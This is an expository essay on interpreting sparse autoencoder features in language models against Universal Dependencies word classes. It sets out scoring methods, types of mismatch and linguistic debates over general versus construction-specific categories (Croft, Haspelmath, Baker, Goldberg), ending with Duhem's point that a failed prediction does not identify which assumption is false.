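# When sparse features do not match treebank categories: evidence against the features or against the categories?

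## Treebank categories, sparse features and the ways they can fail to match

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active "features" drawn from a very large stock. Researchers often compare these features with the categories in treebanks, the collections of sentences in which linguists have marked word classes and syntactic structure. Features and categories seldom match one to one. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) found no single feature in LLaMA-3-8B that covered the nouns. They needed a group of 34 features for at least one to be active on 95% of the nouns, and a group of 16 for adpositions (prepositions and postpositions).

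When sparse features do not match treebank categories, the autoencoder may have divided the model's activity badly, the model may have missed real grammar, or the labels may be wrong. Attributing the mismatch to the autoencoder or the model assumes that noun is a general category, the same class wherever it appears. Construction grammar gives a reason to doubt that assumption. Linguists in this tradition describe a language as a stock of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and meaning that range from single words to abstract sentence patterns. They expect categories to be construction-specific, so the items that can fill a slot in one construction need not be the same as those that can fill a slot in another. If they are right, a set of features that ignores the boundary around "noun" may describe English better than the treebank does.

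### What a treebank records

A treebank is a collection of real text in which annotators have given each word a class and a place in the structure of its sentence. Bondielli and colleagues used GUM, an English treebank of 14,353 sentences from genres as different as legal documents and social media. Its labels follow Universal Dependencies (UD), the most widely used scheme. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory behind UD. By November 2020, the scheme covered 183 treebanks in 104 languages.

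UD has 17 word classes. Most are close to the parts of speech of school grammar, with some finer divisions (common nouns apart from proper nouns, main verbs apart from auxiliaries) and extra classes for punctuation, symbols and leftovers. It also has 37 relations between words. Each word except the main predicate depends on one other word, its head, and the relation says how. De Marneffe and colleagues use the sentence *the dog chased the cat from the room* as an example, and under their rules the full annotation comes out like this:

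| Word | Word class | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | DET (determiner) | dog | det |
| dog | NOUN | chased | nsubj (subject) |
| chased | VERB | none | root |
| the | DET | cat | det |
| cat | NOUN | chased | obj (object) |
| from | ADP (adposition) | room | case (marks the noun's role) |
| the | DET | room | det |
| room | NOUN | chased | obl (modifier of the verb, neither subject nor object) |

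Many other grammars start from constituents, which are groups of words that behave as a unit. Bracketing each group in the same sentence gives ((the dog) (chased (the cat) (from (the room)))). Some of these groups are easy to recover from the UD table. For example, *the dog* is *dog* plus everything that depends on it. The verb phrase *chased the cat from the room* is harder to recover because the subject also depends on *chased*, and no UD relation marks off the verb phrase from the rest of the sentence. A feature active exactly on verb phrases would match a familiar unit of syntax but have no matching label in UD.

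The scheme also records properties such as number, so *dogs* is marked "plural" in addition to its class. Every word must receive exactly one of the 17 classes, and de Marneffe and colleagues grant that some borderline cases require a somewhat arbitrary choice for the sake of consistency.

### How a sparse autoencoder arrives at its features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation vector for each token, which is a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ = 4,096 in LLaMA-3-8B). Each number is usually hard to interpret on its own because it responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is based on the idea that meaning lies in directions, which are particular mixtures of the $d$ numbers, and that any one token needs only a few directions.

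Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder takes in the activation vector $x$ and computes $z$, a list of $n$ feature activations, where $n$ is much larger than $d$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and each row tests $x$ for one pattern. The vectors $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

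$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by the activation of its feature, adds up the results and restores the offset, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

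The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the activations and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) that without such a penalty, the network could reconstruct $x$ perfectly by copying each of the $d$ numbers into its own feature, and the features would be uninformative.

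Gao and colleagues prefer a variant that drops the penalty. Their encoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})),$$

and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The number $k$ is typically a few dozen. The autoencoder that Bondielli and colleagues used follows this design and has 131,072 features, 32 for every number in the activation vector. The whole set of features that one autoencoder learns is its dictionary.

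A toy case shows how the penalty can favour narrow features. Suppose $x$ has two numbers, with the offsets left out, and the first number tracks "plural" and the second "person". A word like *teachers* gives $x$ = (3, 4). One dictionary describes it with two features, directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), at activations 3 and 4. Another describes it with one dedicated feature for plural people, direction (0.6, 0.8), at activation 5. Both rebuild $x$ exactly. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the dedicated feature if the combination is common enough to justify a place in the dictionary. A narrow feature can therefore come from the loss as well as from a distinction the model itself makes, and researchers disagree about which of the two it reflects.

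Neither loss refers to grammar, and the autoencoder is not trained on treebank labels. People or other language models name the features afterwards, based on the tokens on which each one is most active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. When the concept is "noun", this definition gives the one-to-one standard that the features in LLaMA-3-8B failed to meet.

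### Scoring one feature against one label

Features and labels have to be compared on the same units, but treebanks label words and models process tokens, so a comparison needs a rule for matching them. Solinsky and Pakhomov mention *upholds*, which Pythia-70m, a small open model, splits into *up* and *holds*. Bondielli and colleagues give each word the features of its leftmost token, which here would mean comparing the label "verb" with the features of *up*. Models like Pythia-70m also process text from left to right. After *The city houses*, the last word may be a verb (*The city houses ten thousand people*) or a noun (*The city houses are smaller than the country houses*). A mismatch on such a word is weak evidence about the categories, because the annotator has seen the later words that settle the question and the model has not yet processed them.

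Once features and labels share the same words, the usual scores are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words on which the feature fires that carry the label. Recall is the share of the words with the label on which the feature fires. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number that is high only when both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose a text of 1,000 words contains 200 nouns, and a hypothetical feature fires on 60 words, 54 of them nouns. Its precision is 54/60 = 0.90, its recall is 54/200 = 0.27, and its F1 is about 0.42. A second feature that fires on 667 words, including 180 of the nouns, has a precision of 0.27, a recall of 0.90, and the same F1. The first feature picks out a subset of the nouns fairly cleanly, while the second picks out a much larger set of words that includes most of the nouns. A report that gives only F1 omits this difference,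 which matters most for the dispute over categories.

The line between a match and a mismatch is a convention. *Tree SAE* (2026) tests features on the first letters of words and treats a feature as representing a letter when its F1 is above 0.4. By that rule the narrow toy feature would count as a noun feature, though it misses nearly three nouns in four. The paper also treats a letter as split over several features when adding another feature raises F1 by more than 0.03. Suppose a second toy feature fires on 80 other words, 72 of them nouns. Together the two features have a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.63, which raises F1 to 0.74, so "noun" would count as split.

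The scores also depend on the settings of the autoencoder. In the letter tests of *A is for Absorption* (2024), features tended to have high precision and low recall when few were active at a time, and low precision and high recall when many were. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports a related result for models trained on an artificial language, whose word classes are real by construction because a grammar generates the sentences. One type of autoencoder had features with an F1 of 1 for word classes, but two common types scored lower. A low score on English therefore does not by itself show that the categories are wrong.

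### Five kinds of mismatch

**Several features can divide one category.** If one feature fires on nouns for people, another on nouns for objects and a third on nouns for ideas, each has high precision and low recall for the label "noun", but together they cover it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found something close to this among plural nouns in Pythia-70m, with one feature mostly for people (*women*, *workers*, *citizens*), one mainly for objects (*lamps*, *trucks*, *boxes*) and one for a mixture of art and religion (*poems*, *saints*, *churches*). All of them pushed the model towards plural verbs, so they had the same grammatical effect despite their differences in meaning. Some other pairs of features behaved almost identically, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the autoencoder split one unit in two. A label can also have almost no features. UD marks both singular and plural, but in Pythia-70m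 only one of the four sets of test sentences revealed any feature for singular nouns, and the model seems to treat the singular as the default.

**One feature for several categories.** A hypothetical feature that fires on every noun, verb, adjective and adverb, but never on *the*, *of* or *and*, has perfect recall for "noun" and poor precision. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, report a real case from Gemma 2 2B. They tried to predict whether a feature would be active on a word from the word's class. Single classes such as "verb" predicted this badly, but a merged class of nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs scored about 0.8 for many features in the early layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This merger is hardly arbitrary, since it is close to what linguists call content words. UD has no word class for content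 words or function words, but its rules for choosing which word is the head rely on the distinction between them.

**A feature can cut across categories.** Suppose a feature fires on words ending in *-ing*, whether they are nouns (*the swimming was fun*) or verbs (*they are swimming*), but on no other nouns or verbs. It covers only part of each class, so neither merging the two classes nor splitting one of them would make the labels match the feature. Bondielli and colleagues saw overlap of this sort between adpositions and subordinating conjunctions, which they attribute partly to words such as *after* and *since* that English uses in both roles (*after lunch*, *after we ate*). They also list a feature that ranks among the strongest indicators of determiners, of pronouns and of punctuation. The ranking alone does not show whether that feature covers all of each class or only part of it.

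**Graded activation under an all-or-none label.** A toy feature has activation 9 on *dog*, 5 on *destruction* and 2 on *sick* in *the sick need care*. UD tags both *dog* and *destruction* as nouns, but tags *sick* as an adjective even though it heads the subject. To compute precision and recall, a researcher has to choose a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. With a threshold of zero, *sick* is an error. A threshold of 4 gives a perfect match, and a threshold of 6 loses *destruction*. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision and recall scores measure only whether a feature is on or off. The scores would therefore omit the differences in activation that matter to someone who believes categories are graded, with better and worse members and no sharp boundary. Those differences are still weak evidence for a graded category, because activation can vary with word frequency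 or context regardless of how good a noun the word is.

**Features for which the scheme has no label.** In *the dogs that she saw are asleep*, a toy feature fires on *that*, *she* and *saw*, the words between a plural subject and its verb. UD gives each of these words a class and a relation, but has no label for that position. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied a similar feature. When the main subject is plural, it is active on every word of the clause between the subject and its verb, and it helps the model produce a plural verb after the clause. Gao and colleagues mention a simpler case, a unit that fires at the end of *don't stop* and *can't stop*, where UD labels *stop* as an ordinary verb. Such features score badly against any UD label, but so do features that cut across categories, and telling the two apart requires reading the contexts in which the feature fires. Gao and colleagues also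 concede that their own test for features they expected to find relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

Someone who believes in general categories would be troubled most by features that cut across the classes, and by a split category if nothing in the model treated its parts alike. They could accept merged classes, graded activation and features without a label. A construction grammarian would expect split categories, features that cut across classes, graded activation and features for unlabelled patterns. They would expect one feature to cover several classes only where some construction has a slot that admits them all.

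## The linguistic arguments for general and for construction-specific categories

A linguist who calls *noun* a general category may be making a claim about one language or about all of them. In English, the claim is that the words that can follow *the* are the same words that can take a plural ending and head a subject. The claim about all languages also puts English nouns and Lao nouns in a single class. Bondielli and colleagues worked with English sentences, so the mismatch they found is relevant to generality within a language. Generality across languages matters because UD applies one set of classes to every language.

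### The case for general categories

People use new words in ways they have never heard. Someone who hears *we saw a blicket* can go on to say *two blickets* or *the blicket ran off*. This is easy to explain with a general category, because the listener classes *blicket* as a noun and then applies everything they know about nouns to it. If each construction had its own class, hearing *blicket* after *a* would give the listener no reason to expect it with a plural ending, unless they had also learned that the two classes overlap.

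Infants generalise in a similar way before they reliably combine words. Perkins and Lidz, in *Behavioral acquisition methods with infants*, describe an experiment by Hicks, Maye and Lidz in which infants of 14 to 16 months heard a made-up word after a determiner, as in *my kets*. The speech played for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light beside the loudspeaker, so looking time measured interest. The infants then listened longer to *will kets* than to *her kets*. After hearing *will dak*, they listened longer to *my dak* than to *can dak*. Perkins and Lidz conclude that infants take a word that follows a determiner to be a noun and expect it only where nouns can occur.

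He and Lidz found that the class also carries information about meaning. They showed a spinning penguin to 18-month-olds, who heard either *it's a doke* or *it's praching*, until the infants lost interest. When the penguin then did something else while the infants heard the same words, only those who heard *praching* regained interest. The infants seem to have taken *praching* as the name of the action and *doke* as the name of the penguin.

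A more limited conclusion would also fit the *kets* result. *My* and *her* fill the same slot in the same construction, so the infants may have learned a class of words that follow determiners without linking it to the class that takes plural endings. Jean Berko's 1958 experiment, recounted by Ambridge (2024) in *Language Acquisition*, comes closer to testing that link. Children heard *this is a wug* and had to complete *there are two …*. Among children aged five and over, 97% said *wugs*, compared with 76% of younger children. With words like *gutch*, only about 30–40% gave the right plural, regardless of age. Supporters of a general rule cite the success with *wug*, while opponents cite the lower scores on words like *gutch* and suggest that children were copying similar plurals, of which *wug* has many (*bugs*, *hugs*, *mugs*) and *gutch* few.

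Different tests for a category also tend to agree. *Arrive* can follow *will* but not *the*, and it takes a past-tense ending. *Arrival* has a similar meaning, but it can follow *the* and not *will*, and it takes a plural ending. If these tests picked out unrelated classes, their agreement would be a coincidence repeated for thousands of words. Haspelmath (2018), in *How comparative concepts and descriptive linguistic categories are different*, gives similar examples from other languages, even though he rejects universal categories. Anyone who knows that Spanish *nariz* ("nose") is feminine can predict that it takes the article *una*, and anyone who knows that Russian *kupit'* ("buy") is perfective can predict that its non-past form refers to the future.

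General categories also shorten the grammar. In a language with 10,000 nouns and 20 constructions that have a slot for them, listing which word can fill which slot takes 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 statements. With a category, the grammar needs 10,000 statements of the form "this word is a noun" and 20 of the form "this slot takes nouns", or 10,020 in all. Even 5,000 exceptions would raise the total to only 15,020. But a rival grammar could also avoid listing every pair by grouping the words into smaller classes, and the comparison would then depend on how many classes it needed.

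Some linguists extend the claim to all languages. Baker (2003) works in generative grammar, the tradition founded by Noam Chomsky that looks for principles common to all human languages. He defines noun, verb and adjective syntactically, and holds that the differences among them in particular languages are superficial and have a single underlying source. In chapter 5, he argues that all languages have essentially the same three-way distinction. He grants that a grammar without one of the three is imaginable and could express about as much, so communicative need would not explain the pattern, if it holds.

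Frederick Newmeyer defends a related position. According to a handout by Haspelmath (2007), he argues that typology, the comparison of the world's languages, needs universal formal categories, not just language-specific and meaning-based ones. His opponents, including William Croft, Matthew Dryer and Haspelmath himself, hold that grammatical categories are strictly language-specific, a position that Haspelmath (2008) calls "categorial particularism".

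### Croft's argument from distribution

Croft developed Radical Construction Grammar, and he rejects general categories both within a language and across languages. He restates his argument in a chapter of *Constructions in Sociocultural and Typological Variation* (Fried and Nikiforidou, 2025). It starts from the way linguists show that a word belongs to a category. To show that English has both verbs and adjectives, they point to examples such as these:

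- *Heather sang.*
- *Heather is tall.*
- *the tall woman*
- *the woman that sang*

*Tall* needs a copula (a linking verb, here *is*) in *Heather is tall* and stands directly before the noun in *the tall woman*. *Sang* carries tense without a copula in *Heather sang*, and as a modifier it follows the noun and needs *that*, as in *the woman that sang*. Swapping the words gives *Heather talled* and *the sang woman*, which speakers reject. Croft observes that each of these tests puts a word into a gap in a construction: *Heather __*, *Heather is __*, *the __ woman*, or *the woman that __*. Linguists call this method distributional analysis, and its evidence for a category is always that a word can fill a particular slot in a particular construction.

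Constructions differ between languages, and so do the words that can fill their slots. In Lao, the word for "black" can be a predicate without a copula, just like the word for "die". "His buffalo is black" is literally "buffalo his black". Lao has a copula, but speakers use it with nouns, as in "they were students". The words for "black" and "bark" also modify nouns in the same way. "Black car" is literally "vehicle black", and "barking dog" is "dog bark".

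| Words | Predicate without a copula? | Modifier without a word like *that*? |
|---|---|---|
| English *sang* | Yes | No |
| English *tall* | No | Yes |
| Lao action words ("die", "bark") | Yes | Yes |
| Lao property words ("black") | Yes | Yes |

The tests that separate verbs from adjectives in English do not separate these Lao words. A linguist may find another Lao construction that does, but must then explain why it should count when the others do not. Croft argues that in practice linguists match categories across languages by meaning. They expect the Lao word for "black" to be an adjective because "black" is one in English, and they look for constructions that fit.

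The same problem arises within English. Croft lists four constructions that can define an adjective: modifying a noun (*a tall tree*), following a copula (*that tree is tall*), taking *-er* or *-est* (*taller*) and combining with a degree word (*very tall*). *Tall* passes all four tests, but many words that linguists call adjectives fail at least one. Speakers reject *an alive insect*, *this chapter is entire*, *intelligenter* and *a very even number*. If an adjective must pass every test, then *alive*, *entire*, *intelligent* and *even* are not adjectives. If one test is enough, *quickly* is an adjective, because it combines with *very*. Any definition between these two requires the linguist to choose which tests count, and the distributional method does not determine that choice.

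A phrase can pass one test for the direct object and fail another. Most objects follow the verb without a preposition (*Jack kissed Janet*) and can become the subject of a passive (*Janet was kissed by Jack*). In *Jack weighs 160 pounds*, *160 pounds* also follows the verb without a preposition, but speakers reject *160 pounds is weighed by Jack*. Conversely, they accept *this house was lived in by Claude Debussy* but reject *Claude Debussy lived this house*. Linguists commonly ignore such facts or mark them as exceptions, which Croft calls "methodological opportunism". Goldberg and Suttle (2010), in *Construction grammar*, quote his alternative view that a linguist who uses the passive as a test learns about the passive, not about a global category of direct object.

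Croft also argues that the usual approach is circular. On what he calls the building block model, a grammar has a stock of categories and assembles constructions from them. But linguists identify the categories by looking at which words occur in which constructions, so they must have identified the constructions already. He avoids this circularity by treating constructions as basic. Each slot in a construction then defines its own category, the words that can fill it, and the syntax of a language is a huge many-to-many mapping between words and slots. These categories overlap and do not form a small set of mutually exclusive word classes.

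Croft must then explain why languages resemble each other and why English tests agree as often as they do. He argues that function constrains distribution. People use words to refer, modify and predicate, and they can do each with words for objects, properties or actions. The typical pairings are referring to objects, modifying with properties and predicating actions. English adds nothing to *sharp* in *the sharp thorns*, but it adds *-ness* to refer to the property (*sharpness*) and *are* to predicate it (*those thorns are sharp*). Croft proposes as a universal that the less typical pairings take at least as many morphemes (meaningful parts of words, or whole words) as the typical ones. Lao fits because the universal allows ties, and neither "black" nor "die" takes extra marking as a predicate.

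Croft also expects each construction to cover a connected region of related meanings. Subjects of the English passive tend to be things that the event affects to some degree, which can explain why a house that Debussy lived in makes a better passive subject than 160 pounds. The difference can then be treated as a regularity of the passive instead of an exception to the category "direct object".

### Exceptions or separate categories?

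Croft's examples show that the tests give conflicting results. Whether they also show that English has no general category of adjectives depends on how a grammar should treat such conflicts. A defender of general categories can say that *alive* is an adjective with one restriction, just as *child* is a noun with an irregular plural. Aarts (2007) argues in *In defence of distributional analysis, pace Croft* that the method is less flawed than Croft suggests. If the shorter grammar is better, a general category with a list of restrictions is preferable as long as the list stays short.

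Croft also argues that a linguist who starts splitting classes has no principled place to stop. He found that the adjectives of Lango, a language of Uganda, divide into two subclasses by distribution. In Japanese, the words that might count as adjectives, nouns or "nominal adjectives" divide into six. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, replies that a linguist can stop when all the members of each class have the same distribution. Reiner accepts that these classes may be very small and will not resemble traditional parts of speech, but expects each to have more than one member, because so many words are unlikely to each have a unique distribution.

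Twenty yes-or-no grammatical tests allow $2^{20}$ patterns of results, about a million, which is far more than the number of words a speaker knows. If the words nevertheless fall into a few common patterns, the test results must be correlated. Defenders of general categories explain the correlation by membership in a class, and Croft explains it by similarity of function.

### Haspelmath's two kinds of category

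Haspelmath (2007), in *Pre-established categories don't exist*, agrees with Croft that languages do not share a common set of categories. By a pre-established category he means one that a linguist or a child could choose from a ready-made list. He sees no sign that research is converging on such a list, because almost every newly described language has some category that hardly fits existing schemes. Japanese, for example, has two adjective-like classes, one slightly more like verbs and the other slightly more like nouns.

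Haspelmath considers many long-running disputes pointless without a list of categories to choose from. Linguists have argued over whether German *er* ("he") is a pronoun or a determiner, and whether Mandarin words for properties are adjectives or verbs. Once they have fully described how the words behave, he argues, the choice of label usually makes no substantive difference. He still holds that speakers must have categories of some kind, since they produce sentences they have never heard, and that linguists must posit categories to describe what speakers do.

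Haspelmath (2018) separates descriptive categories from comparative concepts, though linguists often use the same names for both. A descriptive category belongs to one language and is defined by its role in that language's constructions. Linguists create comparative concepts to compare languages, and define them by aspects of form or meaning that they can identify in any language.

His main example is the subject. As a comparative concept, "subject" covers the single participant of a verb like *fall* and the agent of a verb like *kill*. The Latin Subject, capitalized because it is a category of one language, is the noun phrase that has nominative case and controls the verb's agreement. English needs a different definition. Linguists commonly test for the English Subject by checking whether a phrase can move to the position after *believe*, as *the dog* does when *the dog is in the house*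 becomes *I believe the dog to be in the house*. By this test, the Subject of *there are two unicorns in the garden* is *there*, because *I believe there to be two unicorns in the garden* is acceptable. Yet *are* does not agree with *there*, and *there* is not a participant in any event.

Haspelmath likens comparative concepts to "mountain". Once geographers agree on a definition, they can apply the word anywhere, but they learn nothing more about a landform on a new island by calling it a mountain. He likens descriptive categories to social categories such as "boyfriend", which members of a society recognise and can use to predict behaviour. In his account, generative linguists think of grammatical categories as natural kinds, like gold, which has the same nature everywhere.

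A treebank label can act as a comparative concept or as a descriptive category. UD applies a common inventory across languages, which makes NOUN resemble a comparative concept, and Joakim Nivre and Croft have reviewed the scheme from a typological standpoint. But an annotator who decides a difficult English case by checking whether the word can follow *the* is using a descriptive category of English. A feature could therefore match the comparative concept but not the descriptive category, or the reverse.

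Reiner denies that comparative concepts and the categories of particular languages are different kinds of thing. Reiner defines a category as any non-empty set of properties. Category $B$ instantiates category $A$ if $B$ has all the properties of $A$ and at least one more ($A \subsetneq B$). Haspelmath defines the dative case, a comparative concept, as a marker whose functions include coding the recipient of a verb like *give*, when the language marks the thing given differently. Certain Russian and Finnish case forms fit this definition and have further properties of their own. On Reiner's definition they therefore instantiate the dative, and the dative is an ordinary category that applies to more than one language.

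Haspelmath once argued that the Russian Dative could not be an instance of the comparative concept because it has further properties. By 2018, he had conceded this point to another critic, Östen Dahl, and argued instead that the definitions differ, since distribution within Russian defines the Russian Dative, whereas function and form define the comparative concept. One can still object that a Russian form may have the properties in the concept even if they do not define the Russian category. The disagreement is then largely about what counts as an instance. On either account, the comparative concept includes only part of what a speaker of Russian knows about the form.

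### Categories built from use

Usage-based linguists hold that speakers remember much of the language they hear, in detail, and generalise from what they remember. According to Goldberg and Suttle, this is how speakers learn idioms such as *jog someone's memory*, the double-object pattern (*he baked her a muffin*) and even frequent expressions that they could have assembled from their parts. Some of the evidence comes from pronunciation. Joan Bybee observed that people typically say the frequent word *every* with two syllables and the rare word *mammary* with three, while *memory*, which is of intermediate frequency, varies. Speakers could hardly do this without some record of how often they encounter each word.

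Grammatical categories have similar local detail. Speakers have to learn, as a fact about one word, that *blithering* occurs only before *idiot*. The restriction on *alive*, one of Croft's examples, applies to a group of words. English speakers also avoid *the asleep boy* and *the afraid boy*, and Goldberg and Boyd found that speakers extend the restriction to made-up adjectives that begin with an unstressed *a-*. The effect was strongest when they had heard the new adjective in a sentence whose speaker could have put it before the noun but did not. Speakers therefore have a productive class that is narrower than "adjective". A construction-specific view predicts such a class, but the *a-* words could still be a subclass of a general category.

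Michael Tomasello applies the approach to children. As Ambridge describes this kind of account, a child starts with whole phrases such as *I'm kicking it* and *I'm eating it*, and abstracts from them a pattern with a slot, *I'm [ACTION]ing it*. The child forms a fully general pattern of subject, verb and object only later, which Tomasello dated to around the third birthday in most cases. Experiments in which children had to produce sentences with made-up verbs broadly supported him, except where the children already had a suitable pattern for the verb. But studies from 2006 found that children under two could succeed when they only had to match a sentence such as *the duck is meeking the bunny* to one of two scenes. Ambridge concludes that a theory has to account for both early general knowledge and early reliance on specific patterns.

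Whether categories are innate is a separate question from whether they are general. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, review proposals that innate grammatical knowledge helps children to identify syntactic categories, and conclude that it does not. Even if they are right, a child could learn one class of nouns from experience and use it in every construction. Some linguists now cite the success of language models in support of usage-based theory, but the work on children and adult speakers does not depend on that claim.

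### Construction-specific categories can have sharp boundaries

Usage-based linguists often describe categories as both construction-specific and graded, but neither claim implies the other. In a passage that Aarts quotes, Croft writes that the category for a slot has sharp boundaries to the extent that speakers make sharp judgements about what can fill it. If every speaker accepts *a tall tree* and rejects *an alive insect*, the category of words that can fill the slot before the noun has a sharp boundary between *tall* and *alive*, yet it is still specific to one construction. Croft does allow gradience in constructions themselves, which he describes as having more typical and more peripheral members.

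Conversely, a linguist can treat adjectives as a single class with a definite boundary and still regard *tall*, which passes all four tests, as a better adjective than *alive*. Aarts draws firm boundaries between word classes but holds that some members of a class are better examples of it than others.

Bybee's account of the past tense is graded in a stronger sense. She treats a pattern such as *snuck*, *struck*, *strung*, *spun* and *hung* as a set of similarities between individual words, with no separate rule or template. A new verb can therefore resemble these words more or less closely, with no fixed point at which it becomes a member of the group.

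Graded behaviour does not always indicate a graded category. Children in Berko's test did better with *wug* than with *gutch*. A usage-based linguist can explain this by how many similar words the children knew, and a generative linguist by limits of memory and attention that affect how well a child applies even a rule the child fully knows. Neither explanation requires *gutch* to be less of a noun than *wug*.

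### Can constructions be more basic than categories?

In *Concerning (Radical) Construction Grammar*, Itkonen (2006) responds to Croft's charge of circularity by accepting that linguists use constructions to find categories and categories to analyse constructions, but denying that this circle is vicious. A learner hears whole utterances and tentatively divides them into parts, including rough versions of nouns and verbs. The learner then uses these to analyse new utterances, finds that they do not quite fit, and revises both the categories and the sentence patterns. Itkonen calls this process a spiral because each round improves on the last.

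Itkonen objects that Croft's way of avoiding circularity leaves constructions undefined. In his 2001 book, Croft referred readers to psychological research on categorisation for a method of identifying constructions, but did not discuss that research in detail. Itkonen adds that construction grammarians count categories as constructions, which makes it hard to say what it means to derive categories from constructions.

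Croft's later chapter in Fried and Nikiforidou gives a partial answer. He defines a construction by its form and function together, and expects people to recognise constructions, like other kinds of thing, from cues of varying reliability. A passive, for example, has *be*, a participle and sometimes *by*, and it makes the agent less prominent. Function gives a learner evidence beyond the distribution of words, so constructions are not simply undefined. But to recognise the participle as a cue in new passives, a learner needs some grasp of a class of verb forms. Learning in both directions, as in Itkonen's spiral, therefore seems more plausible than deriving every category from constructions already identified. It could produce either broad or narrow categories.

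Many construction grammarians already posit general constructions. In Goldberg and Suttle's analysis, *the squirrel cracked his nut* combines a construction for each word with the noun phrase, verb phrase, transitive and subject–predicate constructions. Specific constructions inherit properties from general ones. For example, *what's this fly doing in my soup?* conveys that something is unexpected, a meaning specific to that construction, but its word order comes from patterns shared with other questions.

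A noun phrase construction that can fill slots in hundreds of other constructions is very close to a general category. Croft could reply that the noun phrases that can be passive subjects still differ from those that can directly follow a verb. These positions are compatible if speakers know both a broad category and the restrictions on each slot. Some usage-based linguists would reject this too, because they doubt that speakers store the abstract pattern at all. As Ambridge notes, "construction" may be shorthand for a fuzzy cluster of remembered utterances.

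### Predictions about sparse features

None of these linguists makes predictions about sparse autoencoders in the works above, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their positions. These inferences also depend on the assumptions that a language model has learned what each view attributes to speakers and that the dictionary represents it faithfully.

On these assumptions, features that divide nouns by meaning do little to decide between the views. Pythia-70m's separate features for plural people and plural objects could correspond to subclasses of a general category or to clusters of remembered uses. Features that divide nouns by slot, such as one for passive subjects and another for nouns after *the*, would be more informative if nothing in the model treated these nouns alike. The usage-based view with abstract constructions allows both broad and narrow features, so it fits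 the widest range of results and any one result supports it the least.

| View | Expected features | Result that would be hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| General categories (Baker, Newmeyer) | One noun feature, or several with a common grammatical effect, in every construction | Noun features that differ from slot to slot and have no common effect |
| Language-particular categories (Haspelmath) | Broad features within English, with boundaries that follow English constructions | The same category boundaries in many unrelated languages |
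| Construction-specific categories (Croft) | Overlapping features for the fillers of different slots, with sharp or gradual boundaries | One noun feature that the model uses in the same way in every construction |
| Usage-based, with abstract constructions (Goldberg and Suttle) | Features for specific phrases and for broad patterns, with effects of frequency and typicality | Broad features only, with no effect of frequency or typicality |
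| Usage-based, with stored examples only | Many narrow, overlapping features for similar expressions | A broad noun feature that works equally well for unfamiliar words |

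## What a mismatch can and cannot refute

Someone who expects to find one sparse feature for English nouns is making at least six assumptions. The feature should be there if all six are true, but it may be missing if even one is false.

| Assumption | What may have happened if it is false |
|---|---|
| English has a general category of nouns | There was no single class for the model to learn |
| The model has learned the category | The model gets by with narrower patterns |
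| The model stores the category as a direction | The information has some other shape, such as a curve |
| The dictionary isolates that direction | Training split it into features for people, objects and ideas |
| The labels are right | Annotators drew the boundary in the wrong place, for instance around *sick* in *the sick need care* |
| The score detects the match | The researcher set the threshold for "firing" too high or too low |

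Standard sparse autoencoders treat concepts as directions, but concepts can have other shapes, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) cite Joshua Engels and colleagues' finding that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. A feature that detects one direction responds to only part of a circle. According to *Projecting Assumptions*, the form of the encoder in every autoencoder design limits which activation vectors a feature can respond to, so features match concepts only if the model arranges its concepts in a way that suits the design.

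A dictionary without a noun feature may still contain everything needed to recognise nouns, spread over several units. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) records, for artificial data, which units are active on every example of a concept. An autoencoder with no such unit may still hold information about the concept. The training text matters too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat data. It did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

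*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives four possible reasons for failing to find a grammatical feature: the choice of representation, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data and the encoding procedure. All four concern the method rather than the labels or the grammar of English.

### Why a failed prediction does not identify the false assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in the early twentieth century. A hypothesis leads to a prediction only in combination with other beliefs, including beliefs about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one belief in the group is false, but not which one. If $A_1$ to $A_6$ are the assumptions in the table, then

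$$(A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots \land A_6) \Rightarrow \text{match}$$

and therefore

$$\text{no match} \Rightarrow (\lnot A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor \dots \lor \lnot A_6).$$

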